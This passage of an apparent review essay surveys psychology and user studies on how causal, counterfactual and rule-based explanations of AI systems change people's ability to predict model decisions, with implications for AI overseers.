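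Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could succeed by memorizing ten colours. Each also had a feature suited to a cold or hot climate, such as heavy insulation or use on safaris. For half of the participants, every Dax suited the cold and every Kez suited the heat. For the other half, two of the ten vehicles were exceptions, because the researchers swapped the climate features of one randomly chosen Dax and one Kez in each round.

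When the pattern had no exceptions, explainers learned slightly faster, though the difference could have been due to chance. When it had two exceptions, they learned more slowly, and 52% of them never completed a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Afterwards, explainers were better at classifying a climate feature on its own and worse at classifying a colour on its own.

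A second experiment had 164 people learn which of ten fictional individuals often gave to charity. Names and pictures identified the individuals, while age and personality predicted giving, either perfectly or with two exceptions each. The comparison group knew they would have to explain everyone's behaviour later, so both groups had reason to expect that explanations existed. Explaining made no significant difference to errors when the patterns were perfect and increased errors when there were exceptions. Explainers did significantly worse on the exceptions and were still doing worse in the fifth and final round, after seeing the right answers four times.

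Williams and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the harm from explaining. In the vehicle task with exceptions, participants could get a perfect score only by memorizing, so time spent looking for patterns didn't help. They point out that ignoring exceptions can help when the exceptions are noise. But an overseer often cares most about exceptions. Suppose a model refuses requests for dangerous chemistry unless the request looks like a school exam. Someone who has explained a dozen refusals as the model avoiding harm might dismiss its answer to one exam-style request as a fluke.

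The experiments suggest that rule-based explanations will make people's predictions of a model's behavior more accurate on cases that follow the rule and less accurate on exceptions. An increase in average accuracy would hide the loss on exceptions.

People may not be satisfied with a rule that has exceptions, even when the rule states them. Kon and Lombrozo's *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction* used eight invented creatures that ate either flies or crabs. Three of the four fly-eaters lived on land, and three of the four crab-eaters lived in water. For some participants, the two exceptions were both newborns, so a habitat rule with an exception for newborns predicted every creature's diet. A subtler rule needed no exceptions: fly-eaters' snouts pointed up, and crab-eaters' snouts pointed down.

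Explainers found the snout rule more often than people who just wrote down their thoughts, which reproduces the robot result with rules that make causal sense. Kon and Lombrozo found no evidence that having the newborn rule available reduced this difference. They conclude that explainers want a pattern without exceptions, even when a rule with exceptions predicts perfectly. The support for this conclusion is fairly weak, because explaining had no significant effect in the first experiment among participants who saw the newborns as exceptions. The second experiment had only 103 participants after exclusions, and its overall effect was right at the usual significance threshold.

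Their ratings are more encouraging for people who write rules for overseers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the snout rule 2.4 points above the plain habitat rule when the exceptions had nothing in common, but only 1.2 points above when the exceptions were newborns. People may accept an exception more readily if they can see a reason for it.

### The preference for simple explanations

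When several explanations fit the same facts, people tend to choose the simplest. In Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, participants explained a patient's symptoms by either one disease or two, knowing how common each disease was. For example, suppose one disease causes both symptoms and affects 1 person in 1,000. Two other diseases cause one symptom each, occur independently, and each affect 1 person in 20. About 1 person in 400 then has both of them, so the two-disease explanation is 2.5 times as likely.

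Lombrozo found that people took probabilities into account, but they preferred an explanation with two diseases to one with a single disease only when it was much more probable. When the instructions stated which explanation was more likely, simplicity no longer influenced their choice.

*How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports experiments in which participants choosing between causal explanations strongly preferred simple ones. Participants also liked explanations that included something people could control, such as a disease that responds to medication, but they still preferred a simple explanation without a controllable element to a complex one with it. Counterfactual explanations weakened the preference for simplicity.

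A preference for simple explanations, like Kitcher's preference for fewer patterns, helps people forecast what a system will do only when the system is simple. People would probably prefer "refused because of high debt" to "refused because debt was high relative to income", even though the longer explanation is a better guide to the loan model. Lombrozo's results suggest that telling readers how many past decisions each explanation gets right could counter this preference, which would be easy to test.

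### Mechanisms and purposes

The content of an explanation also affects which new cases people consider relevant. In a 2006 experiment by Rehder, some participants read that an invented species, the kehoe ant, is immobile in cold weather because of its thick blood. They expected other ants with thick blood to be immobile too, almost regardless of how many other features those ants shared with kehoe ants. A causal statement can therefore change people's forecasts a great deal, but it improves them only if the stated cause is the real one.

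*Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014) compares mechanistic explanations, which mention parts and processes, with functional explanations, which mention purposes. One of the paper's invented plants, the narp, has a speckled pattern. A gene called XP2 causes the pattern, which attracts butterflies that help with pollination. All 484 participants in the second experiment read both the mechanistic and the functional facts about the plants or objects they studied. They then read one more sentence that gave either the mechanism or the function as the reason for the feature.

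Next, participants learned about two further speckled plants. One had the XP2 gene, but its speckles served as camouflage. The other had a different gene, but its speckles attracted butterflies. If the narp's pattern turned out to be very dense, how likely was it that each of these plants also had a dense pattern? Averaged over all the invented plants, animals and objects, ratings on a nine-point scale were:

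| New case | After a functional explanation | After a mechanistic explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same function, different mechanism | 6.07 | 5.69 |
| Same mechanism, different function | 5.57 | 5.67 |

Functional explanations made people more willing to generalize to cases with the same function, but mechanistic explanations had no significant effect on generalization to cases with the same mechanism. The functional effect was small, though it came from a single sentence that repeated something participants already knew.

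In the first experiment, 252 people answered an open question about why the plant or object had its feature. Functional explanations appeared in 193 answers and mechanistic ones in 91, with some answers including both. People who wrote functional explanations gave ratings about 0.9 points higher for cases with a shared function, while writing a mechanistic explanation was not reliably related to the ratings.

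Lombrozo and Gwynne measured what people expected, and their questions had no correct answers, so their results don't show which kind of explanation makes predictions more accurate. For an AI model, functional and mechanistic explanations can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose a model refuses to help a would-be poisoner. A functional explanation is that it refused in order to prevent harm, and a mechanistic one is that the request contained the word "poison". Someone who accepts the functional explanation should expect the model to help a gardener get rid of poison ivy and to refuse a request for an untraceable sedative. Someone who accepts the mechanistic one should expect the model to refuse the gardener and possibly answer the request for the sedative.

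If people treat AI models as they treat narps, they will tend to base their predictions on purpose, even when they have also read about the mechanism. Those predictions would be good for a model that responds consistently to the aim of a request, but poor for one that responds to surface features. An accurate mechanistic explanation might then improve simulatability less than it could, because readers don't make full use of it.

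### Holding one possibility or two in mind

According to the psychologist Ruth Byrne's theory of counterfactual thinking, people who read "the model refused because debt was high" initially imagine one possibility, in which debt is high and the model refuses. They know that there are alternatives but have to think further to bring them to mind. When they read "if debt had been low, the model would have approved", they imagine two possibilities from the start, the counterfactual one with low debt and an approval, and the real one with high debt and a refusal.

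Eye-tracking supports this account. Orenes and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who heard a counterfactual looked at pictures of both the facts and the imagined alternative, while those who heard a causal statement looked only at pictures of the facts. Other experiments have found that people draw more inferences from counterfactuals than from factual statements.

Considering the extra possibility takes mental effort, which may be why people who keep diaries of their thoughts in studies record fewer counterfactual explanations than causal ones. This effort also makes the theory's prediction for a busy overseer uncertain. A counterfactual supplies the comparison, which should help under time pressure, but a reader with many features to consider may not be able to hold both cases in mind.

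In relaxed conditions, when a counterfactual and a causal explanation mention the same feature, the counterfactual should lead to better forecasts for inputs in which that feature has changed, because the reader has already imagined such a case. It should offer little advantage when something else has changed. Eye movements can't settle this because they show what people think about while listening, and someone who reads the causal explanation may work out the alternative before making a forecast. User studies with AI systems have since compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

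Those comparisons usually keep the content the same, but people choose different content when they come up with their own causal and counterfactual explanations. Mandel and Lehman found in 1996 that people asked for causes of a car crash tend to mention strong causes that regularly go with crashes, such as a drunk driver. When people imagine how the crash might not have happened, they tend to mention conditions that could have prevented it, such as the victim taking a different route home. Knowing about the drunk driver is much more useful for predicting other crashes. To help people forecast what an AI model will do, a counterfactual explanation needs to change a feature that matters in many cases, and the easiest way to reverse one decision may not involve such a feature.

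### Overrating one's own understanding

People are also poor judges of whether they understand a mechanism well enough to predict anything from it, as Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and read an expert's explanation.

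People rated their own understanding lower after trying to write an explanation, and lower still after answering a diagnostic question. After reading an expert's account, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Their data imply an effect of about half a standard deviation. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

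The fall in ratings has replicated well, but its cause is less certain. The usual account is that trying to explain a zipper shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three preregistered experiments that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of their knowledge of things they haven't tried to explain. After explaining a zipper, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a comparison group who copied out a text instead, because second ratings can drop without any attempt at explanation. Failing at one explanation may therefore make people more modest about their knowledge in general, which is useful but doesn't show them where their gaps are.

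Part of the illusion may come from the question. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, a person who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to operate it, not how short-range radio works. People may therefore rate their understanding highly because they know what a device does.

Chromik and colleagues reported the same illusion in 2021 among people using an AI system that predicts whether borrowers will default. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the worry that people will also overrate their understanding when they mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. A fluent account of a model's mechanism could easily have this effect. Overseers who read such an account would probably rate their understanding highly whether or not their forecasts improved, then lower their ratings after making a few forecasts and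 seeing the results. This is another reason to score forecasts rather than ask readers how well they understand.

### Making an explanation and receiving one

In the experiments with robots, vehicles and zippers, participants produced the explanations themselves, whereas overseers usually receive explanations from an algorithm, a colleague or the model. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* describes a category-learning experiment that separates coming up with the right rule from judging it against the evidence, and reports that explaining helps people come up with it. Someone who reads that glorps have pointy feet already has the rule, so they don't need that help.

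The benefits that Williams and Lombrozo found therefore apply most directly to an overseer who studies a model's outputs to work out what produces them, but also to researchers who write explanations for others. The tendency to overgeneralize could be worse for readers than for writers, because a reader who receives only the rule can't notice the two exceptions in ten that the writer saw but overlooked.

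The experiments by Rehder and by Lombrozo and Gwynne come closer to the overseer's situation, because participants received explanations and then judged new cases. They show that explanations influence people's predictions, but not that the predictions become more accurate. In a more direct experiment, one group would receive a rule, a second would explain the same examples, and a third would do both. All three groups would then predict new cases, and their accuracy would be scored separately for cases that follow the rule and cases that don't.

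The invented categories are also very small. The colours, bodies and feet in the first robot experiment can combine into only 256 robots, and a short rule sorts the examples perfectly. A language model can receive far more varied inputs, and there may be no short rule that covers its behaviour. The tests didn't go far beyond familiar cases either. The most unusual robots had feet of a new shape, but the feet were still either pointy or flat.

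## Causal statements against counterfactuals in user studies

Counterfactuals and causal statements about an AI system's decisions help people about equally when they predict new ones. People often prefer counterfactuals, though, and so do the researchers who design explanation methods. By 2022 these researchers had proposed more than 100 ways of generating counterfactuals, but few had checked whether users benefit. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which only 21% included any test with users.

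### A blood-alcohol app

Warren and colleagues told 127 online participants that they were testing SafeLimit, an app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The simulated app applied the Widmark equation, a standard way to estimate blood alcohol, to five features: units of alcohol, time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

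In the training phase, participants read the details of 40 people, one at a time. For each person they answered "over", "under" or "don't know", and then saw the app's decision with a short text. One example was Sarah, who weighs 64 kg and drank 4 units in 90 minutes on a full stomach. The app put her over the limit. The text depended on the participant's group:

- The counterfactual group (41 people) read that with 3 units instead of 4, Sarah would have been under the limit.
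- The causal group (43 people) read that Sarah was over the limit because she drank 4 units.
- The control group (43 people) read only that Sarah was over the limit.

In the test phase, participants judged 40 new people without seeing the app's decisions or any explanations. They then rated eight statements about how satisfying the explanations were and eight about how much they trusted the app, each on a five-point scale.

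| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The accuracy figures combine both phases because the explanations had a similar effect in each. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically reliable. People who saw counterfactuals had a simulatability gain of 4.6 points over the control group, or about two more correct answers in every 40, and made roughly 11% fewer errors.

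The causal group did not differ reliably from either of the other groups. The counterfactual group scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the causal group. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval for that gap from about 1.5 points in favour of causal statements to about 6 points in favour of counterfactuals, so the experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage for counterfactuals.

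Warren and colleagues also report a reliable trend in the order counterfactual, causal, control. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), other researchers use that order as the fixed human result against which they compare AI models standing in for participants. But a trend test can be significant just because the first and last groups differ, so it doesn't establish that causal statements are worse than counterfactuals.

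If counterfactuals have a small advantage here, it may come from the extra decisions they reveal rather than from their form. A participant who read that Sarah would have been under the limit with 3 units learned the app's decision about a second, slightly different person. After 40 cases, the counterfactual group had seen 80 decisions, while the other groups had seen 40. Warren and colleagues make the related suggestion that people disliked the causal statements because these, unlike counterfactuals, added no new feature value. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing the causal group the same 40 extra people and the app's decisions about them.

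### Why gender was easier than weight

Participants did better on categorical features, which had only two values each, than on continuous ones. Each test question directed participants to one feature, for example by asking for a judgement given the person's weight. Accuracy on gender and stomach fullness rose between training and test, but accuracy on units, weight and duration stayed about the same. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values matters, because the cases included 36 different weights and 60 different durations. The pattern was similar in all three groups, so they attribute the improvement to practice rather than to the explanations.

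The choice of cases suggests another reason. Each gender case was a person whose result would flip if only the gender changed. The same amount of alcohol produces a higher blood level in a woman than in a man of the same weight, so the rule "women over the limit, men under" was correct for every gender case. Similarly, "empty stomach over, full stomach under" was correct for every stomach case. No rule that simple works for weight, because someone who weighs 75 kg may be on either side of the limit. A participant who relied on these shortcuts would have scored well on the test but would have misjudged a woman who had drunk one small glass of wine.

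Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), includes two further experiments, with 136 and 211 participants. From all three experiments, Warren concludes that counterfactuals improve understanding, do slightly better than causal statements, and are easier to understand when they mention categorical features. *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024) gives an extended account of this work.

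The thesis also proposes a method that ensures counterfactuals refer to categorical features. *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, by Warren, Smyth and Keane, develops the same idea. This should make explanations easier to read, but it could leave an overseer with a less accurate understanding of the model. If a lending model depends mainly on income, an explanation that mentions only whether the applicant owns a home leaves out most of what someone needs to predict the model's decisions. Replacing exact incomes with "low" and "high" would keep the right feature, but the reader would no longer know where the threshold is.

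### The same content in different words

Celar and Byrne (2023) matched the content of counterfactual and causal explanations in four experiments. One counterfactual, for example, was that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and the matching causal statement was that she was under it because she drank little. Neither version gave a number for the alternative.

Some participants used SafeLimit, and others used ChemSafe, an invented app that used features such as pH and exposure duration to judge whether chemicals were safe to handle. Celar and Byrne made the ChemSafe cases by relabelling the features in the SafeLimit cases, so the underlying logic was identical. But participants knew something about alcohol and almost nothing about the chemical measures.

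In the first experiment, 177 people saw 16 decisions with explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements, but predicted equally well and with equal confidence after reading either. Familiarity made a much larger difference to accuracy, which was about 66% for SafeLimit, the familiar app, and about 56% for ChemSafe, the unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50%.

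The result fits poorly with the theory that counterfactuals help because readers hold two possibilities in mind, at least when the task is to predict someone else's decision. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't measure simulatability gain, the improvement in prediction due to explanations. ChemSafe participants did only six points better than chance, and that improvement may have come from seeing the 16 decisions rather than from the explanations.

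Celar and Byrne suspected that the extra possibility is more useful to people who are deciding for themselves. In their second experiment, 173 people imagined that the details in each new case were their own and said whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. An answer counted as correct if it matched the app's decision. This time, counterfactuals had a small but reliable advantage.

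That advantage depended on the app's judgment. People who had read counterfactuals were about 15 points more accurate than people who had read causal statements when the app judged a case safe, but about 8 points less accurate when it judged a case unsafe. Celar and Byrne propose that an explanation is most engaging when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual does this when the real outcome was good, and a causal statement does it when the real outcome was bad.

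Counterfactuals may simply have made people more willing to say yes. The only possible answers were yes and no, so someone who is right more often on safe cases and wrong more often on unsafe ones is saying yes more often. Participants as a whole leaned towards caution and did better on unsafe cases, so saying yes more often would raise their average score even if they were no better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. Whatever the reason, people who had read counterfactuals were more willing to drive when the app put them over the limit.

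Counterfactuals can also influence risky choices in other settings. Dai reports experiments in which an AI system recommended the less typical option in a standard risky choice. People rarely switched to that option on the recommendation alone, but a counterfactual explanation led them to switch. An explanation that changes people's decisions without improving their prediction of what the model will do is a hazard for someone who has to decide whether to allow a model's action.

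### When the app is wrong

Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation in their last two experiments. SafeLimit classified people slightly under the limit as over it, and vice versa. Its explanations implied, for example, that drinking less would raise a person's blood alcohol. In one experiment, 184 people predicted the app's decisions, and in the other, 186 people made their own decisions.

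Familiarity now made predictions less accurate. People predicted the reversed SafeLimit correctly 42% of the time, compared with 52% for the reversed ChemSafe. The figures for people's own decisions were almost the same, at 43% and 53%. Counterfactuals and causal statements did equally well in both experiments, and people were still more confident about alcohol than about chemicals.

People seem to have learned little about the reversed app. In the first experiment, participants predicted the correct version of SafeLimit 66% of the time. The same judgements would have matched the reversed app 34% of the time. Those who saw the reversed app matched it 42% of the time, so seeing 16 wrong decisions, each with an explanation, had changed their predictions only slightly. Anyone who realized that the app was always wrong could have reversed their own judgements and scored about 66%.

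Celar and Byrne suggest that people assume an AI system is trying to reach the right answer and can do so. They acknowledge that an app that is wrong every time is an extreme case. Still, overseers most need explanations when a model behaves unexpectedly, and people in these experiments mostly relied on what they already believed.

### Other kinds of contrast

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested explanations of context-aware systems, which respond to information about their users' circumstances. The explanations answered four questions: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, how to make it do something, and what it would do if the circumstances changed. According to Warren and colleagues, all four improved prediction and diagnosis compared with no explanation, but "what if" explanations did not help appreciably more than the others. The result therefore doesn't show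 that contrasts are what make explanations useful.

Changing the tense doesn't seem to matter either. *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (Dai et al., 2022) compared counterfactuals, which describe how an outcome could have been different, with "prefactuals", which describe how it could be different in future. The 243 participants used a simulated app that advised dairy farmers on grass growth, or an equivalent app set on an alien planet. The two kinds of explanation helped them equally.

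The task made more difference. People were more accurate at diagnosis (working out from an outcome whether a cause was present) than at predicting an outcome from its causes. Overseers deciding whether to allow a model to operate mostly have to predict, so a study that measured understanding only by asking people to diagnose past decisions could make an explanation look more useful to overseers than it is.

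A more informative kind of counterfactual gives a range of values instead of one. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested this with 236 people and an AI that estimated house prices from ten features. Participants saw no explanation (the control group), importance scores for each feature, a counterfactual with a single value, or one with an interval. When participants could see the AI's estimate, the interval group judged the true price of a house better than the control group did. When they later had to predict the AI's estimate from the features alone, no group did significantly better than the others.

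The interval group also handed the decision to the AI significantly more often than the control group when they could see all ten features. The ranges made people more willing to rely on the AI but no better at predicting what it would do. Röber and colleagues describe the increased reliance as trust. Relying on the AI was probably sensible here, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but it would be less sensible with a worse model.

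### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Röber and colleagues measured trust by what people did, but most researchers ask people for their opinions. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), for example, asked people whether they preferred a causal explanation, a counterfactual or no explanation for events in automated rooms, and had them rate how clear and useful each type was. Such answers can help a designer decide what to display, but they are poor evidence about whether users can predict what the system will do next.

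People's opinion of an explanation can be higher or lower than its effect on their accuracy would justify. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites Wang and Yin's finding that counterfactuals improved people's predictions on test cases but did not reliably increase their confidence. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactuals came closer than other explanations to raising users' accuracy but fell short of the researchers' threshold. People don't always prefer counterfactuals. The same paper cites work by Xuan and others in which people found them harder to understand than feature-importance scores.

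The preference for counterfactuals in the blood-alcohol study may also owe as much to disliking causal statements as to liking counterfactuals. Compared with bare descriptions, satisfaction was about two points higher with counterfactuals and about three points lower with causal statements, though neither difference was reliable by itself. A series of causal statements can look arbitrary. A participant might read that one person was over the limit because she drank 4 units, and then that another was under it because he drank 4 units. Both statements can be true, because the two people differ in weight or some other feature, but together they make the same cause appear to have opposite effects.

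Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation people like but don't learn from could lead them to trust an app they don't understand. They find their results fairly reassuring, since people who read counterfactuals were more accurate than the control group and did not trust the app reliably more. The results are less reassuring for an overseer, because the counterfactual group still got more than a third of the cases wrong, and the researchers did not check whether individual participants knew which of their predictions to doubt.

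### Mistaking the model for the world

Counterfactual explanations can also give people wrong ideas about the world outside the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group answered without any mention of AI. Another read that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group read the same prediction with a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse.

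For each factor, participants rated how strongly they expected it to go with a high salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it to earn more. Reading the AI's prediction raised their expectations. Adding the counterfactuals did not raise them further, but it did make participants more likely to recommend the action. The counterfactuals led them to treat the factors more as causes of a high salary, without making them think the factors predicted it any better. The effect was fairly small, and it did not appear for education or employment sector, which most people already regarded as causes.

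Typing "penthouse" into the AI system's form changes its prediction, just as moving the needle in Woodward's barometer example changes the reading. But renting a penthouse doesn't change anyone's salary. The counterfactual was true of the AI system, so someone forecasting the system's output would have been right to rely on it, but it was a mistake to apply it to Tom.

Tešić and Hahn then tested a warning with 271 new participants. Some read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary need not cause it, and that the explanations were about these correlations. Among people who received counterfactuals, the note reduced how much they recommended the actions, to about the same level as among people who saw only the AI's prediction. The note might not fully restore people's original beliefs, because in this experiment people who saw only the prediction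 still recommended the actions more than people who had not heard about the AI.

Participants also read the note on a page of its own and again before each set of questions, so a single line at the bottom of a screen may be less effective. Tešić and Hahn did not test causal statements, so their results don't show whether counterfactuals mislead people more than causal statements do. A causal statement such as "The AI predicted a low salary because Tom does not rent a penthouse" might mislead people just as much.

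### A system with few surprises

SafeLimit is easy to explain because it follows one short formula in which more alcohol always raises the result and more weight always lowers it. Most adults already know these relationships, so they can learn little from an explanation except where the threshold lies. In a model learned from data, a feature may raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others. People would have more to learn from explanations of such a model, and one kind might then help them more than another.

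Each explanation also mentioned only one feature. Whether 4 units puts someone over the limit depends on their weight, their gender, how long they spent drinking and what they ate. No explanation included these trade-offs, so participants had to work them out by comparing cases. Celar and Byrne made this especially hard by choosing people with blood alcohol between 0.06% and 0.09%, close to the limit of 0.08%, where a good prediction depends on exact quantities. The explanations also used words such as "more" and "few" instead of numbers. A test like this is unlikely to reveal any advantage counterfactuals have from showing where the boundary is.

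The test cases came from the same range as the training cases. Warren and colleagues used two sets of 40 people, and each set served as training for half of the participants and as the test for the rest. This is a good way to make sure neither set is easier, but it means the experiment contains no unusual inputs.

For ordinary inputs to a simple system, choosing between causal ("because") and counterfactual ("if") explanations probably changes people's prediction accuracy by no more than a few points. An overseer should care more about which features the explanations mention and whether they include actual values. None of these experiments tested how the two forms compare for a complicated model or for inputs far from the explained ones.

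### Explanations for changing a decision

Defenders of counterfactuals can reply that forecasting is the wrong test. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Examples*, describe counterfactuals as hypothetical examples that show people how to get a different prediction. Someone refused a bank loan wants to know what to change, or whether the bank used a wrong figure that they can dispute. They don't need to predict decisions about other applicants, so one accurate point on the model's decision boundary near their own case may be enough.

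This reply is fair, but testing it calls for a different experiment. Researchers could give people a decision and an explanation and ask them to find a change that produces the result they want, as in the counterfactual task that Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed. Warren and colleagues cite little evidence on this, and it is discouraging. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke found in 2020 that people were less accurate when they had to come up with such a change than when they had to predict an outcome. The penthouse example suggests that the change must also be one a person can make in the world, and that making it must improve whatever the decision-maker cares about. Otherwise, the explanation only teaches people how to get round the model.

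A counterfactual designed for an applicant may be a bad one for an overseer. Mothilal and colleagues want the suggested changes to be feasible for the user, which would exclude changes to age, since applicants can't make themselves younger. But if a model refuses people because of their age, an overseer needs to know that, both to predict its decisions and to judge whether to allow it.

Their other requirement, diversity, should help both applicants and forecasters. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) argues that a single counterfactual may mention only facts that are correct and that the applicant can't change, even when other changes would have worked. Several different counterfactuals would give the applicant more options. They would also show a forecaster several points on the decision boundary, and so give some idea of how the features trade off. Warren, Keane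 and Byrne gave their participants one counterfactual per decision, as did Celar and Byrne, so their experiments don't test whether several would help people predict better.

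## Rules and decision sets in user studies

A counterfactual gives a reader one point on a model's decision boundary, whereas a rule covers a whole region of inputs. Rules should be better for predicting a model's output, provided they match the model throughout that region. Some models consist entirely of rules, so anyone who applies the rules correctly will get the model's output. Other rules approximate a model that works differently, such as a neural network, and can predict its output incorrectly.

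### Models made of rules

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using models that people can read directly. In Hase and Bansal's summary of her argument, a model is interpretable if people can understand its computations, and explanations added afterwards are approximations that may mislead.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) recounts a medical case that shows the benefit of inspecting a model. A model trained on pneumonia patients had learned that asthma goes with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors treated patients with asthma more aggressively, and it appeared in both the training and test data. Test scores therefore couldn't reveal the problem, but researchers found it by inspecting the model.

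*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) proposed models made of independent if-then rules, called decision sets. In the older decision list, each rule applies only if none of the rules above it did. A lender's list might begin "if income is above 60, approve; otherwise, if debt is above 25, refuse". Someone who read only the second rule would wrongly expect the model to refuse a high-income applicant with large debts. A decision set would contain the complete rule, "if debt is above 25 and income is at most 60, refuse", which a reader can apply without the others.

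Lakkaraju and colleagues asked people multiple-choice questions about where a model's decisions change and had them write descriptions of its classes. People did both faster and more accurately with decision sets than with other rule-based models designed to be readable. The decision sets were also about a third the size of rule-based models from other methods, so their shorter length may explain some of the advantage.

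*No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for readable models, questions whether people can find the reason for a decision by inspecting such a model. The paper counts a reason as adequate only if it guarantees the decision and includes no unnecessary features. Suppose a model first checks whether an applicant owns a home, then refuses anyone with a debt above 25 in either case. A reader who traces a homeowner's refusal will find "owns a home, debt above 25" and may conclude that home ownership mattered. To discover that it didn't, the reader must also check the other branch, which becomes laborious in a large model.

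### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online to find out what makes a decision set hard to use. Participants read that a machine-learning system had worked out what various aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed. Using aliens meant that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each question gave three observations about an alien and a decision set, in which one line might recommend dairy or vegetables for any alien that is calm. There were three tasks:

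- In forward simulation, participants chose a recommendation that the system would make.
- In verification, they judged whether a given recommendation agreed with the system.
- In the counterfactual task, they judged whether the answer to that verification question would change if one observation changed.

The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand, so that they could vary one kind of complexity at a time.

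| What they varied | Values tested | Effect on response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines in the decision set | 2, 5, 10 | About 1 second more per line |
| Terms in each line's output | 2, 5 | About 2 seconds more per term |
| Intermediate concepts, each combining several observations | 1, 3, 5 | About 6 seconds more per concept |
| Defining those concepts separately, by name | Yes or no | 8 to 13 seconds more |
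| Repetitions of the relevant observations | 2, 3, 4, 5 | No reliable effect |

The effects of lines and terms were statistically reliable in only one of the two settings (food or medicine), but the effects of concepts were reliable in both. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time. In the loan example, a writer might define "overstretched" as having more debt than income and use the word in several rules. The results suggest that readers would be faster if the writer spelled out the condition each time, at least while the term is new to them.

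None of these kinds of complexity reliably affected accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, and they seem to have spent longer on harder questions instead of making more mistakes. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits, so a hurried overseer could not count on the same result. The participants were also better than average at this kind of reasoning, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't answer a set of three practice questions correctly, which left 367 of the 900.

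Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got more of them wrong. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the technical report on these experiments, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) suggest that people first work out the original case and then reason about the change. Someone who gets each case right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions correctly, since two errors cancel out. The measured drop was sometimes larger. In the experiments on decision set size, it was equivalent to a fall from 90% to 62–69%. Keeping the first result in mind while working on the second may cause further errors.

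Overseers often ask counterfactual questions, such as whether a model would have made the same decision about a person of another race or gender. Participants found these questions difficult even with a complete and accurate account of the system on their screens. With a real decision set, an overseer could answer them by running the model on the altered input. People's own reasoning matters more when they scan the rules for problems nobody has thought to test.

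The experiments show how much effort it takes to apply an explanation that is always right. They can't measure simulatability gain because they had no group without rules.

### Rules for insulin advice

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested whether people can learn a system's behaviour from rules that they see one at a time. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and used a system that advised a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. The system was fictitious. Its advice depended on thresholds for six factors, such as alcohol, exercise and sleep, and three further factors had no effect.

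In the first experiment, 45 people saw 18 situations with the system's advice. One group also received contrastive rules, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30 degrees. Another group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where different advice had been correct. A control group received no explanation. All three groups then predicted the advice in 30 new situations and chose which of the three factors shown had decided it.

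People who had read rules identified the decisive factor better than both other groups, but they did not predict the advice significantly better. They also rated their own understanding higher than the control group did. Across all participants, these ratings were almost uncorrelated with prediction accuracy (r = −0.007).

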